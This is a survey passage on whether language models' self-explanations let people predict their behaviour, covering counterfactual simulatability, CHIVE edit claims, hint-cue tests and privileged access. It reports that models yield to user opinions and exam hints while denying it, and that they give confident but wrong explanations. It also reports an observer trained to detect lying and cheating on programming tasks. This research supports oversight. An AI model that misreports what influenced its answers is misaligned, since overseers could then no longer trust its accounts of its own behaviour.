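A prose explanation also implies predictions, even if it doesn't name an edit. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, built a test on this idea. They call an explanation counterfactually simulatable if it lets people predict the model's answers to new variants of the question.

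GPT-4 answered yes when asked whether it was hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that most people in Morocco are Muslims and pork is not commonly eaten there. A reader would expect it to also answer yes when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, but it answered no. The explanation was sensible but gave a wrong idea of how GPT-4 would answer the second question.

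For each explanation, a language model wrote up to ten related questions, and people said which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each one. Precision is the share of these predictions that match the actual answers of the model being explained. If people infer answers to eight questions and six match, the precision is 75%. A second measure, generality, is higher when the questions with predictable answers differ more from each other.

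GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84% on yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, and GPT-3.5's had about 77%. People's explanations of their own answers had a precision of 91.5%, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4's on the same questions. Precision differed little between models writing their reasoning before the answer and justifying the answer afterwards. It was practically unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation (a correlation of 0.01), so training models to write explanations that people like would probably not make the explanations more accurate.

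These models are now several generations old. The test also didn't measure how well people could predict the answers without an explanation, so common sense may account for much of the 80% precision.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without an explanation. People or language models saw a question, the model's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted the model's answer to the follow-up. They then predicted again with the model's explanation. The follow-up questions came from seven methods. Three language models wrote some of the questions freely, and the other methods made a specific kind of change, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact.

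With the explanation, a weaker language model's accuracy rose by about 31 points on average and a stronger model's by about 15. The 28 human participants, who predicted GPT-4's answers, gained much less.

| Type of follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| an assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
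| a relevant fact added | 76% | 82% |
| a word replaced by a related one | 76% | 80% |
| "all", "most" or "some" exchanged | 82% | 84% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations consistently improve predictions for both people and language models, but the evidence for people is weak. With 100 predictions of each type, the overall gain was about 15 more correct answers out of 700, which could be due to chance. Like the small user study of GloVE, this result doesn't establish that people learned anything useful. Their confidence, however, rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, and an explanation that makes people much more certain but hardly more accurate may do more harm than good.

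The language models' gains are also hard to interpret. Without explanations, the weaker model was right on only 40.5% of the questions with an added fact, which is worse than chance. This is probably because the language models could decline to guess, which counted as an error. If so, part of the gain came from the models declining less often when they had explanations. On the questions that people also answered, a language model made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, so it is a poor substitute for human participants.

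The result depends on the type of question. There was a gain of 6 points on questions with an added fact, but a loss of 2 points on GPT-3.5's questions.

### Predicting changes in open answers

Chen and colleagues tested only questions with two possible answers. If a model writes a summary, many different summaries may fit its explanation, so nobody can say whether a prediction was right. CHIVE avoids this problem because each of its claims is only about whether a named behaviour would become more or less frequent.

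Karvonen and colleagues first used the claims to test three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and estimated how likely a claim was to be true, with or without one of the tools. They measured how well these estimates separated true claims from false ones using AUROC, the same measure as the ROC-AUC used to test LIME-LLM.

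For Gemma, Opus scored 0.814 with the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. The tools' output often included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. One tool's output included such a statement for only 3 of 479 claims whose edit did change the behaviour.

### Training models on the results

To test whether practice improves a model's poor knowledge of its own decision boundary, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on tens of thousands of claims about themselves. After one of its own answers, the model read a claim about an edit and had to reply yes or no. Opus had investigated the smaller model, but the larger model had investigated itself, so the larger model's progress can't be due to copying a stronger model.

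Both models improved substantially on new claims. They came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without special training. This was also true for claims from staged conversations unlike those in the training data.

The skill also carried over to tests with inserted hints, which the training had not included. The researchers add a cue to the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", and compare the model's answers with and without it. In another version, a user asks whether someone in a story behaved badly and adds an opinion, which serves as the cue. The model then has to say whether its answer would change without the cue. In each cell, the first number is how often it said yes when the cue had changed its answer, and the second is how often it said yes when the cue had not.

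| Model and type of cue | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% / 100% | 82% / 9% | 67% / 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam hints | 99% / 99% | 83% / 53% | 75% / 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 32% / 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hints | 19% / 1% | 45% / 1% | 62% / 3% |

Before training, the smaller model nearly always answered yes, so its answers were uninformative. After training, it could tell the cases apart, especially with opinions. The larger model also improved, but in 89% of the cases where the user's opinion had mattered, it still answered that it had not. Its probabilities separated the cases better than its yes-or-no answers did.

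Someone who doesn't know what to ask about needs an open-ended explanation. The researchers therefore also trained both models to write CHIVE's reports when asked why they had behaved as they did. In the hint tests, the researchers checked whether the explanation named the cue as a cause whenever it had affected the model's behaviour, and only then. The larger model's accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.68, compared with 0.64 for Opus.

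Most of that gain came from the cases with user opinions, where accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.65. With the exam hints, it rose only from about 0.68 to 0.71. The smaller model didn't improve. It had learned to attribute its answers to the user's opinion, but it did so in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in 82% of those where it hadn't.

The researchers also gave the open explanations to five other language models, which had to predict the outcomes of CHIVE's edits. The explanations didn't help before the explaining models were trained. After training, they helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones worse. The trained models' explanations named specific edits with great confidence but were often wrong. Strong predictors could already work out a good deal from the conversation, so relying on a wrong explanation hurt their predictions more.

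In another study from 2026, Harry Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations did help others predict the models' behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this study was about classifications of tabular data, while CHIVE deals with unusual behaviour in open conversations.

### Does a model know more about itself than another model can learn?

A model that predicts its own behaviour may have learned from examples how it tends to behave. It may also have privileged access, meaning information about its own internal state that an outside observer lacks. To test for this, researchers can train a second model on the same examples. If both models predict the first model's behaviour equally well, there is no sign of privileged access.

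Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 claims about Qwen, and then did the same with claims about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it.

Karvonen and colleagues report that earlier results conflict. Felix Binder and colleagues found no privileged access in tests with hints, using GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Belinda Li and colleagues did find it in such tests, with the same two models that Karvonen and colleagues used. Karvonen and colleagues consider that the effect may be fragile, and that it may take more training to appear when the behaviour is more varied, because a model first has to learn its general tendencies. They don't claim to know the answer.

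*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a much larger advantage. Its researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own conversations in a separate role called the observer. The training included questions about what the model would do next and, at a later stage, edits made with CHIVE's procedure. They then tested whether the observer could detect behaviour such as lying, cheating on programming tasks and giving in to a user's opinion. The observer reached an average AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.684 and 0.647 for two larger models from other families trained on the same data about Qwen.

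This supports privileged access, but the size of the gap is misleading. Without this training, Qwen scored 0.776 when the researchers asked it about its behaviour, and a more capable outside model that read the conversations scored 0.828. Both did better than the two outside models trained on Qwen's behaviour, so those two may have done poorly for reasons other than a lack of privileged access. It would help to know their scores before training, and to run the reverse experiment, in which one of them is trained on its own behaviour and Qwen is trained on that model's behaviour.

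The two studies also require different knowledge. A model that has just given an answer under pressure may still represent the answer it would otherwise have given, and an observer with the same weights could use that representation. The effect of renaming "max" and "min" concerns answers the model has not yet produced, so the model may not contain any representation of it for an observer to use.

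Anyone who can run the model can answer questions like that one by making the edit and counting the results. Karvonen and colleagues say the same about their own test, and expect self-explanations to be most valuable where no clean edit exists. They give the example of finding out whether an unstated suspicion that it was being tested caused a model's behavior.
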